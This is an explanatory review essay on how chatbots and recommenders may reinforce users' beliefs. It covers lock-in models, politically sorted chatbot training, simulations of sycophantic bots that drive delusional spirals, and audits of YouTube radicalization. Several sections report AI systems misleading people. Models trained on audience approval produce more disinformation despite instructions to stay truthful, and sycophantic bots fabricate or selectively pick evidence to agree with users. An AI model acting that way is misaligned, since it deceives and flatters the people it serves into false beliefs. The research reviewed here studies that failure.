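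The trained models won more contests but also misled more often. Training on comments raised the share of Qwen's posts that contained disinformation from 1.7% to 4.8%, even though Qwen was instructed to stay truthful. El and Zou report this as a 188.6% increase, which is correct but makes a rare fault sound common. Misrepresentation in sales pitches and populism in campaign statements rose in both models. But disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, so approval and accuracy don't always conflict. The simulated audience's preferences were a fair guide to real people's in the one case the researchers checked, where human readers preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches 56% of the time.

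### When users and the model learn from each other

If a model learns from its users while they learn from it, the same evidence can count twice. The woman's suspicion enters the training data, the next model expresses slightly more suspicion, and she takes this as independent support. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this process mathematically, with one chatbot and *N* − 1 users who are all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity.

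Each participant gathers first-hand evidence, which is noisy but right on average, and adds what the others report. The chatbot gives each user's report a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the chatbot's report a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 treats the report as being as reliable as it claims to be, and a weight of 0.1 discounts it tenfold. If *e* is the confidence that first-hand evidence justifies, total confidence changes as follows:

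chatbot's confidence at *t* + 1 = *e* + (*N* − 1) × λ₁ × each user's confidence at *t*

each user's confidence at *t* + 1 = *e* + λ₂ × chatbot's confidence at *t*

Substituting the second line into the first shows that each round trip, from the chatbot to the users and back, multiplies the old confidence by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this number is below 1, the recycled confidence fades and everyone converges on the truth as new evidence comes in. If it is above 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially and outweighs new evidence, which accumulates only at a steady rate. The group then becomes ever more certain of an estimate based mostly on its earliest, noisiest evidence. Qiu and colleagues call this lock-in and prove that the group has no chance of converging on the exact truth when it happens.

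With *N* = 101, there are 100 users, and weights of 0.1 put the group exactly at the threshold, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. If both weights are 0.09, each round trip multiplies old confidence by 0.81, leaving 12% of it after ten trips. If both are 0.11, each trip multiplies it by 1.21, and after ten trips it is almost seven times as large.

This makes lock-in seem almost inevitable for a chatbot with millions of users if λ₁ stays the same as the number of users grows. If the chatbot instead gives each user a weight of 1/(*N* − 1), in effect averaging their reports, the threshold is λ₂ = 1 however many users there are. Lock-in then requires people to trust the chatbot more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each person tends to shrink as a group grows. Their proof also sets no minimum for the error, so an estimate based on the early evidence of 100 people might be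 only slightly wrong.

Unlike reinforcement of each user's own view, lock-in leaves all the users with the same estimate, so some become more convinced of their beliefs while others abandon theirs.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with language models. A hundred copies of GPT-4.1-Nano played people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, and another copy played an expert who summarized those opinions and reported back to them. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. The simulated people shared one underlying model, followed instructions about how much to trust the expert and received no new evidence, so the convergence may be weak evidence about real users.

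The researchers then looked for signs of lock-in in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations between real people and OpenAI's models over a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in what users wrote. This variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. They also tested whether the trend changed on the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, because a newer version may have learned from more recent users. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three. Among the most active users, all six measures of variety fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

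The variety of concepts people mention is a poor measure of what they believe, since they might mention fewer political ideas because they have started using the chatbot for spreadsheets. Three dates are also a very small sample, and anything else that changed around them could have produced the same pattern. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred and describe the evidence as preliminary.

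### When different users train different models

Lock-in assumes that everybody uses the same chatbot. If people choose chatbots by politics and each chatbot learns from its own users, the chatbots could diverge instead. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) starts from an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. Both preferences held even when participants earned money for accurate answers.

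To test the effects of such sorting, the researchers trained pairs of identical models on simulated ratings derived from opinion surveys. In each pair, 90% of one model's raters were Democrats and 90% of the other's were Republicans. They then asked both models 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely. Paired Qwen models gave different answers to 41% of the questions, GPT-OSS models to 21% and Mistral models to 12%. On average, the differences were in the expected political direction. Gentler training, tested only on Qwen and Mistral, reduced the share of differing answers to 3–4%.

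In a simulation of 5,000 users and four chatbots, combining the two processes could produce a spiral in which small differences between the chatbots attracted different users, whose ratings pushed the chatbots further apart. The spiral occurred only when users cared enough about political fit and the chatbots responded strongly enough to ratings. Some realistic settings met both conditions, but others did not. Törnberg and colleagues have not tested whether people would notice the differences their training produced and switch chatbots because of them. The 90/10 split is also deliberately extreme.

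In a test with one small Qwen model, pooling the ratings from both audiences largely prevented the split. Disagreement between the pair fell from 32% with separate ratings to 4% with fully pooled ones. But pooling recreates the arrangement that Qiu and colleagues worry about, in which a single model and all its users learn from each other.

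## In theory, does inventing material reinforce beliefs more than selecting it?

A chatbot's ability to write new material suggests that it should reinforce beliefs more than a recommender does. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a model to explain delusional spirals, long chatbot exchanges in which a user grows steadily more confident in a false belief. The model can also be used to check whether inventing material has a stronger effect than selecting it, because the same simulated user can talk to a bot that may fabricate evidence or to one that may only choose which true item to report. The paper calls the second bot "factual" and compares it to a chatbot that looks up its sources.

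### How the model works

The user wants to know whether vaccines are safe. In the model they are, but neither she nor the bot knows that. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states a view, choosing it at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The bot privately draws *k* pieces of evidence, such as the day's headlines about vaccines.
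3. The bot reports one of them. With probability π, it gives the report that most raises her confidence in the view she has just stated. Otherwise it picks an item at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

The sycophancy rate, π, is how often a bot responds by supporting whatever the user has just said. When a fabricating bot does this, it can misreport an item, for example by claiming that a study linked vaccines to autism when the study found no link. A factual bot has to report items accurately. Neither bot favours a particular answer about vaccines.

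Chandra and colleagues start the simulated user at 50% confidence that vaccines are safe and give the bot two items per round. Each item points to "safe" with probability 3/5 if vaccines are safe and 2/5 if they are dangerous, so a single item is weak evidence. They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They count a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever becomes 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous.

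### When the user trusts the bot

The first simulated user is naive and assumes every report is a true item picked at random. With an impartial bot (π = 0), she almost never spirals. With a bot that always fabricates support (π = 1), she spirals half the time, because the replies carry no information about vaccines and she tends to end up believing whichever view she happens to voice early on. Even at π = 0.1, she spirals significantly more often than with the impartial bot.

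Chandra and colleagues also tested a bot that fabricates at random, regardless of what the user has said. It caused spirals, but fewer at every rate than the bot that fabricates to agree with the user, so agreement does harm beyond that of the false reports themselves. The factual bot caused fewer spirals than either fabricating bot, but still significantly more than the impartial bot from π = 0.1 upwards.

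Some arithmetic that is not in the paper shows why fabricating and selecting differ in effect. An item that points to "dangerous" is 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe (3/5 divided by 2/5), so it multiplies the naive user's odds that they are dangerous by 1.5. An item that points to "safe" divides those odds by 1.5. Starting from even odds, she becomes more than 99% confident in the false view after hearing 12 more items for it than against it, since 1.5¹² is about 130.

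When she voices the false view, the fabricating bot can always support it. The factual bot can do so only if at least one of its true items happens to point the wrong way. Each item points the right way with probability 0.6, so:

chance that a supporting true item exists = 1 − 0.6^k

This is 64% for two items and 99.4% for ten. The table covers the naive user's whole conversation with bots that always try to agree, and with an impartial bot for comparison.

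| Bot | Chance that its reply supports the false view when she voices it | Chance that she eventually becomes 99% sure of it |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 40% | Under 1% |
| Factual, 2 items | 64% | 15% |
| Factual, 5 items | 92% | 40% |
| Factual, 10 items | 99.4% | 49% |
| Fabricating | 100% | 50% |

With only two items to choose from, the factual bot is much less dangerous than the fabricating one. The user has to be about 71% sure of the false view before its next reply is more likely to strengthen that view than weaken it. With ten items, the threshold falls to just over 50%, and inventing material has almost no advantage over selecting it. A recommender's candidate pool is far larger, with millions of videos.

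The less often true items mislead, the larger the pool has to be. In the model, two in five true items mislead. If only one in a thousand did, a pool of ten would contain a misleading item about 1% of the time, and the pool would need about 5,000 items to raise that chance above 99%. No pool is large enough for a belief that no existing material supports, such as the one about vaccine batch numbers.

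Real candidate pools also contain falsehoods, so a recommender can show false material without inventing any. A feed that ranks videos by predicted engagement can show a video about an invented study as easily as one about a real one. The effect on a naive viewer is the same as if the app had invented the study. A recommender with no check on accuracy is therefore less constrained than the factual bot, and possibly less than a chatbot that keeps to reliable sources.

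### When the user suspects flattery

Chandra and colleagues then modeled a user who had been warned about sycophancy. This "informed" user knows exactly how a sycophantic bot picks its replies but not how often it does so (π). She starts out thinking that every value of π is equally likely, and after each reply she updates her beliefs about both the vaccines and the bot.

The warning helps a great deal. The trade site PPC Land notes that the paper's axis for spiral rates stops at 1.5% for informed users and 60% for naive users. If the bot is very sycophantic, an informed user usually notices, discounts what it says and keeps her belief near 50%. The fabricating bot is most dangerous to her when it flatters only some of the time. Her spiral rate is significantly higher than with an impartial bot when π is between 0.1 and 0.5, and it declines from π = 0.6 onward because constant agreement makes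 the sycophancy easier to detect.

A general limit on rational updating, which is not from the paper, helps explain why these rates are so low. Suppose vaccines are safe and the user has the right idea of how the bot might behave. Her odds on "dangerous" start at 1, and their expected value stays at 1 however long she talks. The odds can therefore reach 99 in at most one conversation in 99, so a well-informed ideal Bayesian can spiral but rarely does. This limit applies to the average over all the sycophancy rates she considers possible, so the figure for one particular rate can be somewhat higher.

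For informed users, selection was more dangerous than invention. The factual bot misled them more often than the fabricating bots did, and its spiral rate rose with π instead of falling at the highest values. Chandra and colleagues suggest that sycophancy is harder to detect in a selection of true items than in fabrications. A factual bot with two items to choose from sometimes has none that supports the user, so it has to contradict her, which makes it look honest.

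Unlike fabricated evidence, selected evidence also deserves some trust. Suppose the user says that vaccines are dangerous, and she knows that the bot has two true items and will report one that supports her view if either does. It will find one 84% of the time if vaccines are dangerous and 64% of the time if they are safe. Its report should therefore multiply her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 0.84/0.64, or about 1.3, instead of 1.5. With ten items, the right multiplier is only 1.006, because the bot can almost always find a supporting item whether or not vaccines are dangerous. A larger pool thus makes selection almost as dangerous as invention for a user who trusts the bot, but almost harmless for one who fully understands it.

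Real people seem to fall between the two. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026), 414 students played a game in which one player, the sender, saw whether an urn was red or yellow and some lettered balls drawn from it. Balls marked A made up 45% of the red urn and 10% of the yellow one. The sender could show one ball, or up to three in other sessions, to a second player, the receiver, who guessed how likely the urn was to be red. Senders earned more for higher guesses, whatever the urn's colour, but they could not invent a ball.

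Receivers who saw a single A put the chance of red at 82% on average when the sender had only that ball, and at 64% when the sender had picked it from 50. They were right to lower their guesses, but should have lowered them more. For messages that looked equally favourable, guesses were 17 points lower when the sender had 50 balls to choose from, but the senders' actual behaviour justified a drop of 26 points. With three balls shown, guesses fell by 28 points when a drop of 43 was justified. These students also knew how many balls the sender had, whereas someone scrolling through a feed does not know how many videos the app passed over.

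In the experiment, a larger pool did not always make messages less informative. When senders could show three balls, choosing them from ten instead of having only three made their messages slightly more informative, because a sender who still showed poor letters probably had nothing better. Messages picked from 50 were much less informative, though still more informative than the theory predicts. Farina and colleagues attribute this gap to a minority of "deception-averse" senders, who declined to show good letters when the urn was yellow. Selecting content by engagement score involves no such aversion to deception.

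### When the evidence comes from the user's own guess

The sycophantic bots in these simulations search for the most supportive reply available. Batista and Griffiths show that a bot can make people overconfident merely by producing examples that would be typical if the user's guess were true.

Suppose the user has seen some initial evidence, d₀, and gives each possible explanation *h* a probability p(h | d₀). She states one of them, h\*, choosing it in proportion to those probabilities. An unbiased bot would ignore her guess and draw the next example, d₁, from the real world. After many examples, she would come to favour the explanation that fits the world best. The sycophantic bot instead draws d₁ from p(d | h\*), the examples she would expect if her guess were right. She doesn't know this, so she updates in the usual way:

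p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀) / Σ p(d₁ | h′) × p(h′ | d₀)

The sum at the bottom runs over every explanation h′. To find what she will believe on average, we have to weight each possible example by how often the bot produces it. That frequency is Σ p(d₁ | h\*) × p(h\* | d₀), which is the same sum as the one at the bottom of the formula, so the two cancel:

average new belief in h = Σ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀) = p(h | d₀)

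This last sum runs over all possible examples, whose probabilities under *h* add up to 1. The average belief after the conversation is therefore the same as before, so users as a group have learned nothing.

Individual users, however, become more certain. For example, 100 women might each be 30% sure that the flu vaccine is unsafe. Thirty tell the chatbot that it is unsafe, seventy say that it is safe, and each then receives examples that fit what she said. After a long enough conversation, thirty are convinced that the vaccine is unsafe and seventy that it is safe, so the average belief is still 30%. The women's only mistake is to treat the examples as independent of their guesses, and they can make it without being biased or wanting to be right.

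The derivation applies equally to invented and selected examples because it depends only on how often each example appears. The accompanying experiment tests something closer to selection. Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, starting from 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even, but many people who see this sequence think of a narrower rule, such as "numbers that go up by two". In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated their confidence in that guess from 0 to 100. GPT-5.1 supplied the second and third sequences, following different instructions for different groups.

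| Sequences shown | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default model, with no instruction on which to show | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth group, the researchers told the model to be enthusiastic and validating but did not tell it which sequences to show, and 11.8% of its participants found the rule. People who used the default model did about as badly as those who saw only sequences that fitted their guess, and they too became slightly more confident. The confirming sequences all obeyed the true rule as well, so they didn't help people tell their guess from it. Someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two", for example, might see 8-10-12. Random sequences probably worked best because they ruled out several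 narrow guesses at once. A sequence such as 2-8-14 contradicts "goes up by two" but fits "even numbers that increase".

Confidence rose only slightly among people who used the default model, and fell far more among people who saw random sequences. Uneven dropout complicates the comparison between those two groups, because about 16% of the random group left before giving a final confidence rating, compared with about 2% of the group that saw confirming sequences. Discovery rates did not differ significantly between people who saw confirming sequences and those who saw contradicting ones. Nobody in the study worked without an AI or with a search engine, so the results can't show whether chatbots are worse than either. Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that a number puzzle is abstract and has low stakes, and that beliefs about politics may be harder to shift, or easier if models avoid giving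 offence on such subjects.

### When the user has other sources

In both models, the user learns only from the bot, but the flu-vaccine sceptic also has a doctor, a newspaper and a sister. A simple calculation shows that adding honest sources to the model of Chandra and colleagues changes the result considerably. An honest item points to the truth 60% of the time and away from it 40%, so on average it moves the naive user a fifth of a step toward the truth, where a step multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5. A bot that always fabricates support moves a user who is already sure of the false view a full step away from the truth with each reply, so cancelling that movement takes five honest items per reply.

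She needs much less outside evidence while she is still undecided, because she voices each view about equally often and the bot's replies largely cancel out. With one honest item per reply, the conversation starts to pull her toward the false view only once she is more than 60% sure of it. With two, this tipping point rises to 70%. For the factual bot with two items, one honest item raises the tipping point from 71% to 92%, and two remove it. Outside evidence therefore protects people best early on, and better against limited selection than against invention. This assumes that she gives the doctor's word the same weight as the chatbot's.

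Hearing from other sources helps less when somebody with a fixed aim is selecting from a very large pool. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models the tobacco industry's practice of publicizing real studies that happened to favour it. In the simulations, scientists test a treatment that is slightly better than the old one and share their results. Policy makers hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on only the genuine results that make the new treatment look worse. The policy makers update rationally on everything they hear, but don't allow for the selection. In many simulations, they become almost certain that the new treatment is worse, while the scientists come to agree that it is better.

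Policy makers were harder to fool when they listened to more scientists. But if each policy maker listened to a fixed number, adding scientists to the field often made them easier to fool, because the propagandist had more chance misleading results to choose from. Larger studies made them harder to fool, because fewer such results occurred. If the old treatment works half the time and the new one 55% of the time, about 26% of ten-patient trials will show the new one succeeding in fewer than half of cases. With 1,000 patients, fewer than one trial in a thousand will. Selection is therefore much more effective when evidence is plentiful and noisy than when each piece of evidence is strong.

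Weatherall and colleagues also let the propagandist run new studies and publish only the favourable ones. This was often less effective than sharing other people's results, especially when the scientific community was large and the question was difficult. They argue that outright fraud is risky and usually unnecessary. However, their propagandist has a budget and a reputation to protect, while neither limits a chatbot in the same way, and it can write another supporting argument with very little computation.

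A follow-up to the model of Chandra and colleagues asks whether good evidence can rescue someone who already holds a false belief. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, describe the user's conviction by a number *H*, which is positive when she leans toward the delusion and negative when she leans toward the truth. Leaving out random noise, it changes as follows:

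rate of change of H = −Θ(H) + aH − k_s μ

Here Θ(H) is her tendency to return to her usual view, *a* is the strength of the sycophantic feedback, μ is how strongly the bot's evidence favours the truth, and k_s is the weight she gives that evidence. If she has no initial leaning, a false conviction can sustain itself once *a* exceeds a threshold set by how readily she changes her mind, though strong enough genuine evidence can still reverse it.

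Ghosh and colleagues represent a factual bot that picks its evidence to suit the user by setting μ = −bH, where *b* is how closely the evidence follows her belief. The last term then becomes +k_s b H, and the total feedback rises from *a* to *a* + k_s b. If the threshold is 1, feedback of 0.8 is safe on its own, but selected evidence with k_s = 0.5 and *b* = 1 raises it to 1.3. They conclude that a bot that picks convenient facts is harder to counter than one that fabricates. This adds little independent support to what Chandra and colleagues found with informed users, because it results largely from the assumption that the fabricating bot's evidence favours the truth on average (μ = 1) while the factual bot's evidence follows the user's belief.

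### When the bot doesn't always agree

Chandra and colleagues keep the sycophancy rate fixed throughout a conversation. As a rough guide to real chatbots, they cite a 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues that put the rate at 50–70%. That range probably overstates how often chatbots endorse falsehoods. According to Batista and Griffiths, models in the same study switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases. The best model that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested almost never agreed inappropriately, and a bot like that would be almost impartial in the simulations.

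A fixed rate of sycophancy may also misdescribe why chatbots agree. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that deferring to a user's false claim is part of a generally useful ability to revise answers when given new information. The models studied also changed their answers in response to claims from other sources, and did so more when the claims looked better supported. They continued to defer to the user even when the user's approval was not at stake. If this is right, the woman could weaken the loop by pasting a good study into the conversation, since the chatbot would give weight to the study as well as to her. The study would not have this effect on the simulated bots when they are sycophantic, because they then respond only to what she has just said.

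The models also reduce each reply to a single item for or against. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested fuller replies by giving 1,500 people a series of decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as investing money or forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot before making it. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it. Yet participants who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they had used the chatbot than if they had not.

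Conlon and Schwardmann think the replies contained enough useful information and neglected counterarguments to outweigh the flattery. The flattery did have an effect, since a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic brought people together less, but even that chatbot did not push them further apart than having no chatbot. The tasks were mostly one-off decisions about unfamiliar problems. A chatbot's support could matter more for someone who returns every night to the same suspicion about a vaccine, because they may already have heard the counterarguments.

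## Did recommenders lead people to extreme content?

Tufekci's claim that YouTube recommends increasingly extreme videos prompted a long series of studies, most of them about YouTube and the American far right. Researchers can check whether such recommendations exist by recording what YouTube shows. It is harder to tell whether the recommendations cause people to watch more extreme videos, because that requires estimating what the same people would have watched without them. The studies below measured what people saw, not whether it changed their opinions.

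### Following the links

The simplest method is to collect and follow the recommendations attached to each video or channel, without giving YouTube any viewing history. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) sorted 349 channels into mainstream media and three political communities. "Alt-right" channels promoted fringe ideas such as a white ethnostate. "Alt-lite" channels flirted with such ideas but denied being white supremacist, and the "Intellectual Dark Web" consisted of academics and podcasters who discussed subjects such as race and IQ.

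The researchers gathered over two million recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated a viewer who clicks on five of them at random. Starting from an Alt-lite channel, this viewer came across an Alt-right channel about 4% of the time when following recommended channels, but only about 0.05% of the time when following recommended videos. Even the lower figure overstates the chance, because the video simulation ignored recommendations to channels outside the study, which made up more than 75% of the total.

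Ribeiro and colleagues also traced users through 72 million comments. Of those with light exposure to Alt-right channels in 2018, 23.3% had earlier commented only on Alt-lite channels and 7.6% only on the Intellectual Dark Web. Some people therefore moved from milder channels to more extreme ones, but comments can't show why, and the researchers say their work gives little insight into the cause.

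Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019) concluded in *Algorithmic Extremism* that YouTube's algorithm "actively discourages" viewers from visiting extremist content. They labelled 816 political channels and estimated how many recommendations flowed between the different types. The net flow ran from niche channels towards mainstream ones such as CNN and Fox News, and white nationalist and conspiracy channels received almost no recommendations.

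Ledwich and Zaitsev's data can't support a conclusion that broad, because they collected the recommendations with an anonymous account that had never watched anything. Sancho McCann points out in *A critique of "Algorithmic Extremism"* that the results therefore apply only to new users without a viewing history. Ledwich and Zaitsev assumed that personalized recommendations would not be drastically different, although they had noticed recommendations becoming more closely tailored after each video.

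### Automated accounts with a history

Researchers can supply the missing history with "sock puppets", automated browsers that pose as users. Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022), in *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, trained 100,000 of them. Each watched 100 videos of one political leaning, for 30 seconds each, and then recorded what YouTube recommended. To place a video on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), the researchers looked at the Twitter users who had shared it and counted how many well-known liberals (*L*) and conservatives (*C*) those users followed:

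slant = (C − L) / (C + L)

YouTube's homepage adapted to the puppets' politics. The median recommendation had a slant of −0.25 for left-wing puppets and 0.29 for right-wing ones. Both figures are moderate, since the researchers counted a video as "left" only below −0.6 and as "right" only above 0.6.

The puppets then followed the top "up next" recommendation up to 20 times. For right-wing puppets, the share of right-wing videos grew by a factor of 1.37, from a fifth of the starting videos to about 27%. The average slant of those right-wing videos also rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.83. Left-wing puppets showed a similar pattern, but puppets nearer the centre did not progress to more partisan videos within their own category. Haroon and colleagues describe the rise in slant as radicalization, but 0.05 is a small change on a two-point scale. The scale also measures who shares a video, so the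 rise could reflect a more partisan audience rather than more extreme content.

Sock puppets make no choices after training, so any change in what they see must come from YouTube. But they represent people poorly, because hardly anyone watches 100 political videos in a row with no music, sport or cooking in between. *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content*, which also accounted for personalization, found that YouTube promoted extreme material but Reddit and Gab, a platform popular with the far right, did not.

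### Records of real users

Browsing records avoid this problem because they come from actual people. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2020) used the records of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019. The news they watched on YouTube came mostly from mainstream, largely centrist sources, and their political viewing there reflected preferences that also appeared in their other browsing. But the records did not include the recommendations people ignored.

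In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2022), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues studied 1,181 Americans who installed a browser extension in the second half of 2020. The extension logged their visits and the recommendations beside each video. The researchers used experts' lists to identify "extremist" channels, such as those of white supremacists, and "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as marginalized. Joe Rogan's was the most prominent alternative channel.

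Only 15% of participants watched any video from an alternative channel, and 6% watched one from an extremist channel. People who already subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85% of views of extremist videos. About half of the views of alternative and extremist videos came directly after a visit to a page outside YouTube, compared with 41% for ordinary videos. The heaviest viewers tended to have scored high on hostile sexism in a 2018 survey, so they held these attitudes before the viewing recorded here, though not necessarily before earlier viewing.

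Chen and colleagues also gave the "rabbit hole" a precise definition by adding one condition at a time.

| Condition | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| And this took them to a more extreme type of channel | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| And they did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
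| And they did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Just 1.0% of participants went down the rabbit hole, meaning they reached an extremist video in a way that met all four conditions. But only 6% watched any extremist video, so this happened at least once to roughly one in six of those who did.

The last two conditions also exclude anyone who subscribed because of an earlier recommendation. If YouTube led someone to an extremist channel in 2018 and they subscribed that day, they would appear in these data as a person seeking out what they already liked. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that susceptible viewers may have been radicalized before the study, and they treat their count as a minimum. When people watched an extremist video, 41% of the recommendations beside it were for other extremist videos.

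### Separating the recommender from the user

To find out what the recommender contributes, researchers need to compare people who choose freely with otherwise similar people who follow recommendations. In *Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias*, Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with 1,639 American users in the autumn of 2020. Participants logged into their own accounts and started from a randomly assigned video. Some then clicked whichever recommendation interested them most, while others followed a fixed rule, such as always clicking the first.

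Republicans received more conservative recommendations than other participants only when they could choose what to click. The difference disappeared when participants clicked according to fixed rules. Recommendations closely matched the video a person was watching, and their political range narrowed during the session. However, at least within a single session, they converged on moderately conservative content for both Democrats and Republicans instead of leading each side to its own extreme.

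Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, extended the comparison to heavy viewers of far-right videos, who are rare in surveys. They started with the browsing records of 87,988 Americans and selected 125 viewing histories, of which 32 were centrist and 93 contained varying amounts of far-right material. Four bots, each logged into its own account, watched the first 60 videos of a history, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The others took 60 videos from YouTube's recommendations, by choosing the top one in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar or a random one from the homepage. The researchers then calculated:

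preference = partisanship of the real user's videos − partisanship of the recommended videos

A positive difference means that the real person watched videos that were more partisan than those the recommender would have supplied. The difference was small for centrist histories. For far-right histories, it was positive and grew with the amount of far-right viewing. Each far-right video among the first 60 increased it by 0.002 to 0.003, so 30 of them would add 0.06 to 0.09. On this scale, a video counts as far-right above 0.16. A smaller experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

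Recommendations therefore moderated viewing in the sense that they were less extreme than these users' own choices. Someone who reaches far-right videos through subscriptions and links from other sites may watch little else, while the recommender also offers other videos YouTube predicts they might like. YouTube's efforts to demote borderline videos may also have made recommendations less extreme.

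When a bot switched from far-right videos to videos from a centrist user's history, its sidebar recommendations looked like a centrist's within about 30 videos. Its homepage changed more slowly and still included a few far-right videos after 90. The homepage also took longer to change for bots with a longer far-right history.

The experiment compares choosing videos with blindly following recommendations, so neither bot shows what people would watch if YouTube had none. The real users had presumably clicked on some recommendations themselves, and the formula counts those views as their own preference. The experiment also can't show where that preference came from. If years of recommendations had gradually given someone a taste for far-right videos, as in the models of drift discussed earlier, the bots would start from that taste and the formula would count it as the user's own. Hosseinmardi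 and colleagues also had no data from phones, and they compressed several months of viewing into two or three days.

### Can all of these studies be right?

The conflicting findings can mostly be reconciled, partly because they cover different periods. In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend less "borderline" content. It later reported that viewing of such content through recommendations had fallen by 50%, or by 70% for channels people didn't subscribe to. Chen and colleagues note that nobody outside the company had checked these figures against viewing data. Tufekci could have been right about 2018 and Chen and colleagues right about 2020. No one can now test this directly, because it would require rebuilding the old system, and none of the audits above recorded recommendations from before the announcement. But the change can't explain every disagreement, since Haroon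 and colleagues still found a drift toward more partisan videos several years later.

The studies also compare recommendations with different baselines, so they can reach different conclusions about the same recommender and both be correct. As an invented example, suppose a man with a far-right viewing history would choose 40 far-right videos out of his next 60 on his own, while YouTube's recommendations would give him 25 and a centrist 1. An audit like that of Haroon and colleagues, which compares 25 with 1, can report a strong bias, while one like that of Hosseinmardi and colleagues, which compares 25 with 40, reports a moderating effect.

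Finally, extreme viewing is so concentrated that averages are a poor guide to the people who do most of it. Chen and colleagues found that 0.6% of their participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. In a sample of 1,181, that is equivalent to about seven people. A recommender could have a large effect on a group that small without noticeably changing the average. Small percentages can also represent many people on a platform as large as YouTube. If 1% of its 250 million American users had followed recommendations to an extremist video, that would be 2.5 million people.

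### Supply and demand

*Right-Wing YouTube* (Munger and Phillips, 2022) proposes that people watch extreme content because YouTube made it easy to produce political videos for an audience that already wanted them. Munger and Phillips call the rival view, that ordinary viewers adopt extreme views from the videos the algorithm shows them, the "zombie bite" theory. In an earlier draft, quoted in a reply by Ribeiro (2019), they wrote that "the audience already existed" but had lacked media that matched its views.

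On the supply side, one person with a laptop can make an hour of political video in an hour, while an hour of television takes a large team. Creators don't need many viewers to earn a living, because fans pay to have their messages read aloud during live broadcasts or give money every month. The psychologist Jordan Peterson received more than $33,000 a month this way. On the demand side, Munger and Phillips point to unemployment and loneliness, particularly among young men, who have time to watch and may find a community among a channel's fans that they lack elsewhere.

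Their main evidence is a count of views over time. Viewing of the most extreme right-wing channels had been falling since mid-2017, about a year and a half before YouTube announced its change to the recommender, while mainstream conservative channels grew. A recommender that steadily converted moderates should have produced growth before that change, so the decline counts against the zombie bite theory. It doesn't refute the theory, because total views can fall while new viewers continue to arrive. YouTube had also been removing advertising from many political videos, which made them less profitable to produce.

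The two explanations partly overlap. Munger and Phillips list the recommender among the things that help fringe creators, because it finds them an audience. They also concede that outsiders can't fully separate viewers' interest from the algorithm's influence. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) adds that platforms create incentives for both creators and viewers. A recommender could therefore encourage extreme videos by rewarding the people who make them, and an audit of one user's recommendations would miss this effect. If the supply and demand explanation is right, the woman who doubts the flu vaccine will find anti-vaccine channels because she looks for them, and there will be plenty because people like her watch.

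### Newer audits of TikTok and YouTube Shorts

Recent audits have moved to short videos, where the app plays the next item automatically and the user chooses less. One reason is reduced access to YouTube data. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of Twitter before it became X, explains that YouTube no longer offers the data connection that made many older audits possible.

On YouTube Shorts, recommendations seem to lead away from politics. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) started from videos about the South China Sea and Taiwan's election and found that relevance to the subject dropped after the first recommendation, as recommendations shifted toward entertainment. The audit did not compare users with different political histories, so it shows only the general direction of the feed.

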